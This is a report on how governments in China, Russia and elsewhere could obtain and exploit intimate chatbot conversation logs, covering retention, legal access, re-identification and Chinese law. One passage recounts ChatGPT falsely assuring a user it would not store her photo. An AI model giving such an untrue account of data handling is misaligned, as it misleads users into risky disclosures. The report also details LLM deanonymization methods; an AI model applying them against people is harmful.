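# Intimate chatbot conversations as surveillance material: assessing the risk in China, Russia and the Gulf states

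## How a private conversation becomes a record a state can obtain

Most popular chatbots run on a company's servers, not on the user's own phone. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people use for work and errands and also confide in. Others are companion chatbots, such as Replika or the Chinese app Xingye, designed for continuing emotional conversation. A report by a Sciences Po law clinic and the European consumer organisation BEUC lists memory, constant availability and a humanlike manner among their distinguishing features. With either kind, the provider normally stores a conversation log, a copy of what the user and the chatbot wrote, and a government has several ways of getting it.

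The log matters most when it contains an intimate disclosure, which is something a person tells a chatbot that could harm them, or someone they mention, if a third party learned it. Suppose a woman writes that she has been seeing another woman for a year and that her brother has started asking questions. The message exposes both her and her partner, who did not choose to share this information.

### From the keyboard to the backup

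The first copy of a message may leave a user's phone before she presses send. Many Chinese-language keyboards transmit the syllables she types to the vendor's servers, which predict the characters she wants. Citizen Lab's *The Not-So-Silent Type* (2024) examined such keyboards from nine vendors, and the researchers could recover keystrokes in transit from the apps of all but Huawei. Samsung's own keyboard used no encryption at all. Most vendors fixed the flaws after learning of them, which keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but the vendor still receives the typing whenever cloud prediction is on. Citizen Lab studied transmission and not storage, so how long vendors keep the text is an open question. Protections inside the chatbot app can't prevent this collection, because the text passes through the keyboard first. Apple's and Google's keyboards lack this cloud feature.

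Anyone who can unlock the phone can read the message in the app for as long as the chat history stays there. The app also collects metadata, which is data about a conversation other than its content: the account, phone number, time, network address and device. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists device identifiers and the user's general area, as well as call and message logs and contacts on phones whose permissions allow it. Such data can reveal a user's name even if she never types it.

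Standard web encryption hides the words that pass between the phone and the provider, but an internet company or security service watching the connection can still see which service she used and when. It may also be able to infer the topic. A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, many services send each piece as it is produced, and encryption does not hide the length of what is sent. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognize a topic from the resulting pattern of packet sizes and timings. They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means perfect separation of the target topic from the rest. They then projected the result to traffic in which one conversation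 in 10,000 concerns the target topic, and estimated that for 17 models an observer could identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection extrapolates from a laboratory test on a single topic, and it does not show that anyone is using the technique. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed answers. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, the padding lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although McDonald and Bar Or judge that what remains probably poses no practical risk with present techniques. At worst, an observer at this point could suspect what her subject was but could not read her words, and could keep the recorded pattern indefinitely.

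In an ordinary cloud service, the provider's server decrypts a user's message because the model needs readable text, though some services are trying to change this. A companion app may also pass the message to a second company that hosts the model, and that company may keep its own copy. Some business customers used to buy access to models on terms under which the host stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) ended this for the company's most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, customers using those models have had to accept 30-day retention of prompts and answers, even when they buy through Amazon's or Google's cloud. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. Approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An app's promise to store nothing therefore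 doesn't cover copies kept by the model host.

Next, the company stores a log of the conversation. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT chats until the user deletes them, and Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period. Chatbots often also have a memory feature, which carries facts from one conversation into the next. OpenAI stores these saved memories separately from the chat history. An investigator could find a single line recording that the user has a girlfriend and a suspicious brother more useful than a year of transcripts. Abdalla (2026) notes in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies may also hold inferences about a user, and that a chatbot connected to email or a browser may have access to private correspondence and login credentials.

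People at the company read some conversations too. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan what users write, trained staff assess whatever is flagged, and the company notifies police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Her message would not meet that threshold, but a later one written in anger about her brother might. Google's reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of chats to improve its products. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them, but any names she typed may still be in the text.

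The company also keeps backups so that it can recover from a failure. The user cannot see or search them, but the company's engineers can restore them, and a court can order it to hand them over.

### What deletion removes

If she deletes the conversation, it disappears from her screen at once, but the companies' retention rules put copies elsewhere on a different timetable. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets out the main rules for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out those for Claude.

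| Service | Removal from the provider's systems | What may outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Within 30 days | Saved memories and separately saved files; chats already stripped of the user's identity; anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | On Google's general deletion timetable | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
| Claude | Within 30 days | Chats flagged as breaking the rules, up to two years, and their safety scores, up to seven; training copies without the user's identity, up to five years, if the user allowed training |

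OpenAI and Google still store temporary chats, but for less time than ordinary ones. OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours.

Exceptions for legal reasons can override a company's promise to delete chats. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, though those users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI confirmed that it was doing so, including for temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Terms vary more widely among companion apps. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of six romantic chatbots, three Western and three Chinese. The American service Nomi promises immediate and irrecoverable deletion, while the Chinese apps Maoxiang and Zhumengdao cite laws that oblige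 them to retain logs.

Deleting a chat is still worthwhile because it immediately protects her against someone who picks up her phone. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat to the account. Deletion helps against a demand to the provider only if the demand arrives after the last copy is gone.

### The routes a state can take

Lawful access is any power under a state's own law to obtain data from a provider, whether or not a court must approve. It has two main forms, which differ in how much the provider can see.

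Under compelled disclosure, the provider responds to state demands case by case. OpenAI's (2026) policy, which took effect on 1 January, is a typical American example. US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent for the conversations themselves, and at least a subpoena for account data. They must identify the account and the period, and OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Authorities can also have OpenAI preserve the data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they prepare their legal demand. In emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI may hand over data without legal process.

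A government can start with a prompt and ask the provider who wrote it. Abdalla describes a US case in which a suspect, chatting anonymously with an undercover FBI officer, shared some prompts he had given ChatGPT; the government then asked OpenAI who had typed them. Abdalla considers that request, made in a child-safety investigation, properly limited, but warns that the technique is open to misuse where safeguards are missing. A government that punishes same-sex relationships could ask for every account that had discussed one. As Abdalla says of government demands in general, whether it got an answer would depend on what the provider had kept and whether the provider could link it to a person.

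Direct access gives a security service a standing technical connection to a provider's data, which it can search without sending the company a demand. *Defining Direct Access* (2021), published by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, describes several arrangements: officials with a right to enter the operator's facilities, networks that run through government installations, and equipment that the operator must install. Such arrangements usually extract data in bulk, and the company cannot challenge searches it doesn't know about. Participants in an Internet Governance Forum workshop observed that the term has no official definition, and that this kind of access often happens without a warrant or the operator's knowledge. Both descriptions are based on telephone and internet networks, but applied to a chatbot, direct access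 would mean that officials could search the conversation logs themselves.

The best-known abuses come from telephony as well. Privacy International's *Direct access* describes the crisis in Macedonia that followed reports that some 20,000 people's calls had been unlawfully intercepted, including those of journalists, judges and members of the government. Macedonia was then a candidate for EU membership, so the arrangement is not unique to dictatorships.

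A state can also require the provider to monitor conversations and report certain kinds. Large providers could do this with the classifiers and reviewers their safety teams already use. OpenAI sets its own threshold for calling the police. A statute could set a different one, and the woman's message might then meet it even if no official had previously suspected her.

The remaining routes require no legal authority. All three Western services that Zhan and colleagues studied reserve the right for authorised staff to read content. An employee or contractor with access to the logs may sell them or yield to threats, and a security service can easily threaten someone whose family lives within its reach. Access records of the kind Anthropic keeps make this riskier for the insider, but still possible. An intelligence agency can also break into the provider's systems, or buy what it wants, directly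 or through a company it controls. Users who trust a service's current owner have no say in who owns it next. Nomi's terms permit the use of user content in the "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service, which in the view of Zhan and colleagues turns intimate chat histories into corporate assets.

The police can also take the phone. If it is unlocked and the app is signed in, they can read the saved chat history and memories, regardless of where the server is or how carefully the provider handles warrants. A single officer at a checkpoint can do this in minutes, and so can a brother at home.

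### What data localization changes

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Without it, a government that wants data from a foreign company may have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which it asks the other state to obtain the data through that state's legal process. Governments have long tried to avoid this process. GISWatch's *Intermediary liability and state surveillance* gives the example of the Mumbai police, who in 2007 negotiated a direct channel to Google, reportedly to get the network addresses of people posting objectionable material on its social network, Orkut.

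Requiring providers to store data locally gives the state a more reliable shortcut. Local police can enter the building that houses the server and arrest the people who run it, so a provider may comply with a demand it would have contested from abroad. To read the data, the state still needs lawful access or coercion, and someone in the country must be able to decrypt it. If a copy also remains abroad, two governments can reach the same conversation.

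Storing conversations abroad gives users real but incomplete protection. OpenAI will in some cases answer foreign legal process without a treaty request, if disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. A demand aimed at a same-sex relationship should fail that condition if the company recognises its purpose. A state that expects a refusal can still pressure the company's local staff, recruit an insider, break into its systems or seize the user's phone.

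### Four tests of a legal regime

What matters to the woman is how a state's rules on access work. The word "authoritarian" is too imprecise for judging this, so this report uses four questions to assess the rules.

1. Must an independent court approve access before it happens?
2. Can the provider refuse a demand, or contest it, without punishment?
3. Does the user learn of the access, at least afterwards?
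4. May anyone publish how many demands the state makes?

In this report, a regime is authoritarian to the extent that the answers to these questions are no. Three of the questions correspond to the minimum safeguards that the Global Network Initiative asks of any state using direct access: proper authorisation with supervision and remedies, freedom for companies to disclose what happens on their networks, and notice to the person when their data appear in legal proceedings. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found Russia's interception law deficient on authorisation, supervision and remedies. The question about refusal comes from the Initiative's main complaint, that direct access removes the company as a check.

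Brunner and Hiselius, in *Direct Access Systems and the Right to Privacy*, point out that companies can report how many requests they receive where there is no direct access, the law permits it and publication would not endanger employees. A low count, or none, can therefore mean that the state rarely asks or that it has no need to ask because it has direct access. Similarly, a court that approves every request meets the first question's requirement of independence only on paper.

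Democracies demand chat records too. Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo* that a Washington Post survey found at least 12 US cases in two years in which such records were used as evidence. Some of those users may have learned late that the state had their chats, because US law can forbid a provider to tell them. The four tests also cover only procedure, so a state could pass them all and still prosecute the woman if her relationship is a crime there. Where the relationship is legal, a court has no offence on which to base a warrant for that message.

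Judging the risk to a particular user requires establishing what the record contains, then which law covers it, and then examining the provider's own documents and, last, any technical protection. Throughout, what a law permits, what a service can technically do and what someone has documented are separate findings.

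## What the conversations reveal about a person

Most of a typical conversation log is probably dull, since people use chatbots mainly for practical tasks. Estimates of how much use is intimate range from about 2% to 39%, mostly because companies count messages or conversations while pollsters count people.

### How much chatbot use is personal

OpenAI analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites these figures to reject what it calls the myth that AI is becoming a therapist and companion. The same study also had a broader category, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*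 calls "expressing". It covers reflection, exploration and play, and came to 11%.

Anthropic got a similar result for Claude in 2025, from a sample of about 4.5 million conversations. It looked for "affective" conversations, which it defines as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as counselling, companionship or sexual role-play. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that these made up 2.9% of the total, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

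Only 1.9% of messages are about relationships and private reflection, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is more than 47 million. Sorting messages by topic also misses what people disclose in passing. Someone who asks for help with a letter to an employer that mentions their chemotherapy has disclosed something intimate, but a classifier would probably file the message under writing.

A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), used a wider definition and found more. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Some users asked about immigration routes, medication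 doses or debts, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Since the sample covered only two months, the share of users who ever ask for such guidance is presumably higher than 6%.

Surveys give even larger numbers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 20% for medical advice. Among adults under 30, 20% said they used them for emotional support.

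For Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, including simply to amuse themselves. Of this group, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. The group makes up 27% of adult internet users, and 39% of that 27% is roughly one in ten adult internet users who have told a chatbot something they would not tell other people.

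Both surveys cover Americans, and the companies counted only their own users, so none of these rates can be applied directly to a Chinese companion app or to users in Russia or the Gulf. The rates are also a poor guide to any one person. Someone assessing a particular account can learn more by reading its chat history and saved memories, including requests for help with everyday tasks.

### What people tell a companion

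Companion chatbots produce more detailed records. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Seven lived in China and one in Russia. Between them, the participants had used 14 services, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Xingye and Maoxiang. Thirteen had disclosed personal details as the relationship developed. These included sexual experiences, photographs, traumatic memories, medical conditions, finances, political opinions, where they lived, their jobs, and gossip about other people.

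All 17 said they grew more open as the attachment deepened. One woman said of her chatbot that she would "choose her over privacy every single day". A chatbot's replies can speed up this disclosure. A woman in China told ChatGPT that she wanted to send a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. ChatGPT replied that it would not store the picture, and she sent it. That reply was generated text and had no effect on what OpenAI's servers kept.

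The participants worried about exposure, mostly to people they knew. Eleven feared that friends, relatives or colleagues might see their chats, and seven worried about monitoring by the platform. Fear of political consequences came up less often. One woman in China mentioned the possibility of being reported for having "expressed some political dissatisfaction".

Nine users took steps to hide their own or other people's identities, such as playing a character or using invented names. Several admitted that real details slipped in as their trust grew. A Russian user of the American service Character.ai sometimes wrote in Russian and wished the company luck in reading it. Writing in Russian might once have slowed a human reviewer in California, but current language models process it easily, and a Russian officer could read the messages without their help.

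A study of seventeen volunteers can show what kinds of things people disclose, but not how often. A second small study suggests something similar. Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick (2025) studied 29 Replika users aged 16 to 72, all of whom described their relationship with the chatbot as romantic, Futurism reported. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, users who were more attached tended to share more with the chatbot than they would with a human partner, while others held back on certain topics.

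*'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) draws on 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and on interviews with 23 people, 12 of them in a relationship with an AI. Several of those 12 said they could tell the AI anything without fear of rejection, and eight were willing to hand over their chat histories to help improve it. Zhan and colleagues describe a second group in this study as apprehensive about surveillance, but the concern voiced in the interviews is narrower. One participant, who used AI at work, warned that connected software often has backdoors and that the people who operate it could misuse what they find. Nobody quoted on privacy mentions the state. They may be unconcerned about it or wary of discussing it with a researcher, and the interviews don't show which.

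People who distrust a chatbot's operator may go on confiding because they don't think of the operator as a party to the conversation. *When AI Feels Like a Confidant*, an interview study by researchers at the Community Data Science Collective, found that long-term users often thought of a disclosure as jointly held within their relationship with the chatbot. Users who see it this way don't have the company's database in mind while typing.

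People in distress may leave the fullest records. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which shares its title with the Elon survey but is a separate study, examined users' chat histories and found that high-disclosure conversations often contained personal and emotionally intense stories. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who disclosed more. The researchers acknowledge that unhappiness may be the cause, leading people to seek out chatbots and then tell them more. Either way, some of the most revealing logs would belong to people poorly placed to resist pressure.

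### People who never used the service

Much of what users confide concerns someone else. When Elon University asked respondents what they tell only to an AI, their answers included a partner's cheating, abuse by a spouse, acquaintances' addictions, relatives' health and "things my friends say I need to keep secret". According to The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*, a 51-year-old woman in the Replika study said she used the chatbot because of her husband's birth defect and its effect on their sex life. She said this to researchers, but she could easily have told the chatbot the same thing.

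Some of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed tried to protect others by masking faces in photos or changing names. Changing a name protects someone less than it seems to, because phrases like "my brother", "my manager" or "the woman I share a flat with" identify one person, or at most a few, to a reader who knows whose account it is.

The person described has no account, so she cannot delete the chat, switch off memory or be notified that a government has requested the conversation. She may also have more to lose than the user. The partner of the woman in the previous section, for example, might be a foreign worker who could be deported or a teacher who could lose her post. An inventory of the log should therefore list the people in it as well as the topics, and note what would happen to each person if the wrong reader saw it.

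### Inferring what the user did not write

Someone who reads a chat log can also deduce facts its author never stated, such as their location or sexuality. This is called attribute inference, and language models can do it.

1. The model reads all the chats and collects incidental details. Suppose the woman never names her city or her job, but complains that her shift on the children's ward ends after the last metro, and uses a regional word for bread.
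2. It works out what each detail implies. The ward suggests paediatric nursing, the metro limits the choice of cities, and the word for bread points to a region.
3. It combines the implications and keeps only the possibilities that fit all of them.
4. It states a conclusion with a degree of confidence, which further messages can raise or lower.

The third step narrows the search most, because each independent clue divides the number of people who could match. Suppose one person in ten in a country of 50 million lives in a city that fits, one in 200 of those is a nurse, and one nurse in 20 works with children. That leaves 1,250 people. If the user once mentioned that it was her birthday, three or four remain. These numbers are invented, but the effect is well established. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic finding that postcode,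 birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

Conversations can reveal sexuality in the same way. A user might write only that she and her "flatmate" are taking out a loan and go on holiday together every year, and that she dreads her brother's questions about marriage. A model could infer a relationship from this. The inference could be wrong, since friends also borrow money and travel together, but in a police file it may hurt her as much as a correct one.

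Staab and colleagues were the first to show, in 2023, that language models can infer personal details from text people had posted online. They note, as do Lermen and colleagues, that the models need not be better at this than people, and the signals they pick up are ones a skilled investigator would notice. Investigators' limited time used to restrict such work to a few important targets, but a model can do it for everyone.

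### Putting a name to an anonymous log

Re-identification, the matching of anonymous text to a named person, matters when account data do not identify who wrote a log. The user may have registered with false details, or the provider may have removed the user's identity from the surviving copy. Re-identification also matters for other people mentioned in a log, because the log comes with no account data for them.

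Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage procedure for identifying people from their writing. A language model first summarizes the identifying details in a person's writing. The system then converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches a database of known people for the closest matches. A stronger model compares the top candidates with the original in detail. Finally, the model rates its confidence in the match, so that the attacker can set a threshold and name no one who falls below it. The researchers also tried a simpler method, giving a summary of the person to an AI agent that could search the web.

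The results are given as recall, the share of people the system correctly names, and precision, the share of the names it gives that are right.

| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Web-searching agent, 338 users of the forum Hacker News with identifying details removed | 67% | 90% |
| Web-searching agent, 33 scientists interviewed by an AI | 9 people | 82% |
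| Four-stage procedure, matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles | 45.1% (an older method: 0.1%) | 99% |
| Four-stage procedure, matching accounts across Reddit film communities | 2.8% (an older method: 0%) | 99% |

The agent cost between one and four dollars per person. The test on scientists used the texts most similar to chatbot logs, because they were conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published 125 such interviews after partly redacting them, and Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had no list of the true identities, so they checked the matches by hand, and in two cases the transcript contradicted the profile. Li had earlier tried to identify the scientists in 24 of the interviews and recovered six identities.

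Results would probably be worse for an ordinary user. Scientists publish papers that a web search can find, and nurses usually don't. The Hacker News users had linked their LinkedIn profiles themselves, so they may never have cared much about anonymity. In most of the tests, every anonymous writer also had a match in the database. Lermen and colleagues point out that when few writers have a match, almost any name the system offers is likely to be false. But they were working with public websites, whereas a state could search its population register, hospital staff lists or phone records, in which nearly everyone has an entry. Nobody has published a test of that kind.

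### What a security service could want from it

The most obvious use of these conversations is coercion. An intimate log often reveals both a secret and the person the user is keeping it from, which is what a threat of exposure requires. One of the men Ma and colleagues interviewed worried about users who discover through a companion app that they are gay, and asked what would happen if their parents or partner found out. A security service could use such a secret to force someone to inform on colleagues. It could also pressure people the user wrote about. Where the conduct is a crime, the service could threaten prosecution as well.

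Logs can also contain signs of dissent. Respondents to the Elon survey said they tell AI about political beliefs too controversial to share with others, and one listed "hatred of religion". People may test an opinion on a chatbot long before they voice it elsewhere, so the logs could expose critics who have never acted publicly.

A third use is mapping contacts. Phone records show who called whom, but a chat log may show that the two are former lovers, that one owes the other money, or that they have fallen out, which would help an officer decide whom to approach. The log may also reveal plans. People usually ask how to emigrate or move savings abroad before they do it, so the authorities could use such a question to stop someone at the airport.

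However, a log is an unreliable record of fact. A Chinese user told Ma and colleagues that he mixes real details about himself with invented ones. One Elon respondent admitted to expressing "horrible ideas" to AI because it was impossible to say them to reasonable people. An officer who reads role-play as confession will badly misjudge the user. The log's unreliability protects the user only if someone with power over the case cares about accuracy.

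### Whether security services are doing this

The two cases below show that state bodies use language models to work with text, or want to, but neither shows anyone using chatbot logs as intelligence material.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had it edit status reports on covert influence operations against adversaries at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was making a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement.

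This case shows how much a chat log can reveal. The official, who had professional reasons for secrecy, typed police paperwork detailing a covert operation into a foreign company's chatbot. The company read it, worked out what kind of organisation the user belonged to and made that public. Nothing in the case suggests that Chinese police had obtained other people's chats.

The Russian case is PAUK ("spider"), a system that Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026) describe in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*. Their account draws on documents that hackers took in December 2025 from the contractor, a Kazan company called Micord. The customer was the Second Service of the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency. Earlier investigations had linked that unit to surveillance of opposition figures and activists.

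PAUK was to collect reports from selected websites and Telegram channels and store them with "other materials from closed sources". Officers would use a chatbot to search all of this material, and its answers could include a person's full name, date of birth, region, phone number, number plate and vehicle model. An FSB official expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later. Micord received FSB news briefings from January 2024 to June 2025 to train and test the system. More than 550 items in these briefings came from independent Russian outlets. Micord planned to build the system on Llama 2, a freely downloadable model from the American company Meta.

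Micord stopped work in the autumn of 2025 and never delivered a working system. Feoktistov and Koroleva mention no chatbot logs among the system's sources. It was designed to hold scans and internal summaries, so it could presumably hold chat transcripts too if the FSB had them, but this is only an inference from the software's design. The documents do show that the unit wanted officers to be able to ask a question in plain language and get back a person's details.

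Reading chat logs in bulk is technically feasible, since providers already do it. To study the effects of AI, Anthropic uses a research tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each. A security service with access to the same conversations would only need to change the questions. Some providers are already required to run classifiers that detect users in distress (see the section on China).

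### Mass screening and targeted reading

Such screening could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a security service runs a classifier over the logs of 10 million users, including 1,000 people it is looking for. The classifier detects 90% of these targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then correctly flags 900 people and wrongly flags 99,990 of the other 9,999,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 100,890 flagged users is a target, and the classifier misses 100 targets.

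Because there are 9,999 other users for every target, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. For half the flags to be correct, the service would have to cut that rate to about 0.009%. The next table applies the same classifier to other situations.

| Whom the service screens | Targets among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
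|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, looking for something rare | 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| The 100,890 flagged users, with a second independent test | 900 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10 million users, looking for something common | 300,000 | 270,000 | 97,000 | 74% |
| 200 contacts of an arrested activist | 100 | 90 | 1 | 99% |

In the first row, a flag is very weak evidence against any one person, and a court that understood the arithmetic would give it almost no weight. But a security service may not need a court. It has narrowed 10 million people to about 100,000, whom it can question, put on a watchlist or refuse passports without proving anything. Nearly all of them would be innocent even by the service's own standards, and they could not dispute the flag because they would not know about it.

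A closer look at everyone on the list is also affordable. It would cost between $100,000 and $400,000 at the one to four dollars per person that Lermen and colleagues paid for their agent. The second row shows how much this could help, but it is optimistic because it assumes that the second test is independent of the first. Two models reading the same sarcastic remark will tend to misread it in the same way.

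The third row matters most for intimate disclosures because same-sex attraction, religious doubt and sex outside marriage are not rare, whereas the usual argument against mass screening assumes a rare target, such as a terrorist. If 3% of users have the trait, about three in four of the same classifier's flags are correct. A state could therefore compile a fairly accurate list of gay people from chat logs, even though a search for a handful of conspirators would return mostly false alarms. The 90% and 1% rates are assumptions, and a real classifier might do much worse on slang, fiction and irony.

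Targeted reading, as in the last row, starts with a person the service already has reason to suspect. Half the people on a short list may be involved in whatever the service is investigating, so false alarms hardly matter. An officer might not use a classifier at all. He could read the whole log, compare it with the user's phone and travel records, and question the people it mentions. Finding out what this person has said, and to whom it would matter, is also an easier task, and one sentence in the log may be enough.

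Being one user among millions gives no protection against this. Most compelled disclosure is targeted in this way, as are most of the requests counted in transparency reports. In the woman's case, the targeting could begin with a complaint from her brother or the arrest of her partner, whose phone contains her number.

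## Checking the law in China

Chinese law requires chatbot providers to link most accounts to a real person, monitor for certain content, and help the police and intelligence agencies. These duties come from several statutes, but most are in the Cybersecurity Law, which covers networks in mainland China and the companies that provide services through them. The duties are easiest to check in the order they apply to a conversation.

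The law's first amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China*. Most of the article numbers discussed here rose by two, so the duty to assist the police, which older commentary cites as Article 28, is now Article 30. The numbers below follow CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text from a research centre at Georgetown University.

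### Names and logs

Suppose the woman with the suspicious brother lives in China and opens an account with the companion app Xingye. Article 26 requires companies to obtain a user's true identity before providing a phone line, internet access, or a service for publishing information or instant messaging. A chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because the user publishes nothing and no other person receives her messages. But the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists real-identity verification among the duties that companion providers already had under China's 2023 regulation on deep synthesis, the official term for AI-generated text, images and sound. Even if an app asks only for her phone number, that is enough to identify her, because the phone company had to check who she was.

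An officer with access to the account can therefore find her name without the inference techniques described in the previous section. An invented username hides her only from other users. Providers also have reason to be strict about verification, because a company covered by Article 26 that keeps serving unverified users after an order to stop can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) and can lose its licence under Article 64.

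Article 23 requires companies to keep "relevant network logs" for at least six months. It describes these as records of how the network is running and of security incidents, so they are mostly metadata, such as logins, times and network addresses. It does not require providers to keep the text of conversations. As the first section noted, the apps Maoxiang and Zhumengdao cite legal duties as their reason for retaining logs. The duty is real for metadata, but a company that relies on Article 23 to keep the chats themselves is reading it broadly.

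The distinction affects what deletion achieves. Article 45 of the Cybersecurity Law lets users demand deletion of personal information that a company has collected or used unlawfully, and the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy statute, gives them a wider right to deletion in Article 47. But Article 47 also lets a company keep storing data whose legal retention period has not expired, though it must stop using that data. If the woman deletes her chats, the provider can still hold six months of evidence that she used a companion app most nights after eleven.

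### What the provider must look for

Article 49 requires companies to manage the information "published by their users". When companies discover material that the law prohibits, they must stop its transmission, delete it, preserve the relevant records and report it to the authorities. Article 13 prohibits a wide range of activities, including inciting subversion and spreading pornography or false information that disrupts social order.

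A private message to a chatbot may not count as published, but a Chinese regulation makes that question less important. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually known in English as the generative AI measures, apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through the service must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report to the authorities, whether or not the user has published anything.

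Same-sex relationships are not a crime in China, so the woman's message about her partner should not trigger a report. Sexual role-play with a chatbot might, and so might a question about joining an unregistered church. A provider unsure what it must report will probably report too much, because it can be penalized for reporting too little, but neither law punishes it for reporting a user who turns out to have done nothing wrong. 方's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, a Chinese commentary on the new Cybersecurity Law, says the amendment increased platforms' liability for failing to police content or cooperate with regulators.

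### The rules for companion chatbots

A regulation specifically for companion chatbots took effect in China on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it with four other agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It formally covers "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The table follows the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

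| Article | What the provider must do | Effect on the user's record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Monitor safety for as long as the service runs, and keep network logs as the law requires | Confirms the duty to keep metadata; sets no period for the chats |
| 12 | Have users register and give necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact | Ties the account to a second person |
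| 13 | Identify users in danger, respond, and in serious cases call the guardian or emergency contact | Requires some form of automated reading, and produces a record of each crisis |
| 16 | Encrypt the data and control access to it; let users copy and delete their chats; give the data to no third party unless the law provides otherwise or the person concerned agrees | Protects against advertisers and thieves, but not against a lawful demand from the police |
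| 22 | Assess the service's safety at launch, after major changes and once it has 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users; send the report to the provincial internet regulator, which shares the information with other agencies | Spreads knowledge of what the provider collects; does not call for the chats themselves |
| 29 | Cooperate with inspections by the internet regulator and other agencies, and give them necessary support | Can bring officials to the provider's systems; sets no limit on what they may read there |

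The provider holds the keys to the encryption in Article 16, so the encryption is not end-to-end. The provider must be able to read the conversations to comply with Article 13.

Article 13 requires two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must step in with assistance and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save someone who has told nobody else. But the provider has to run a classifier over everyone's conversations, since it can't know in advance who will be in danger.

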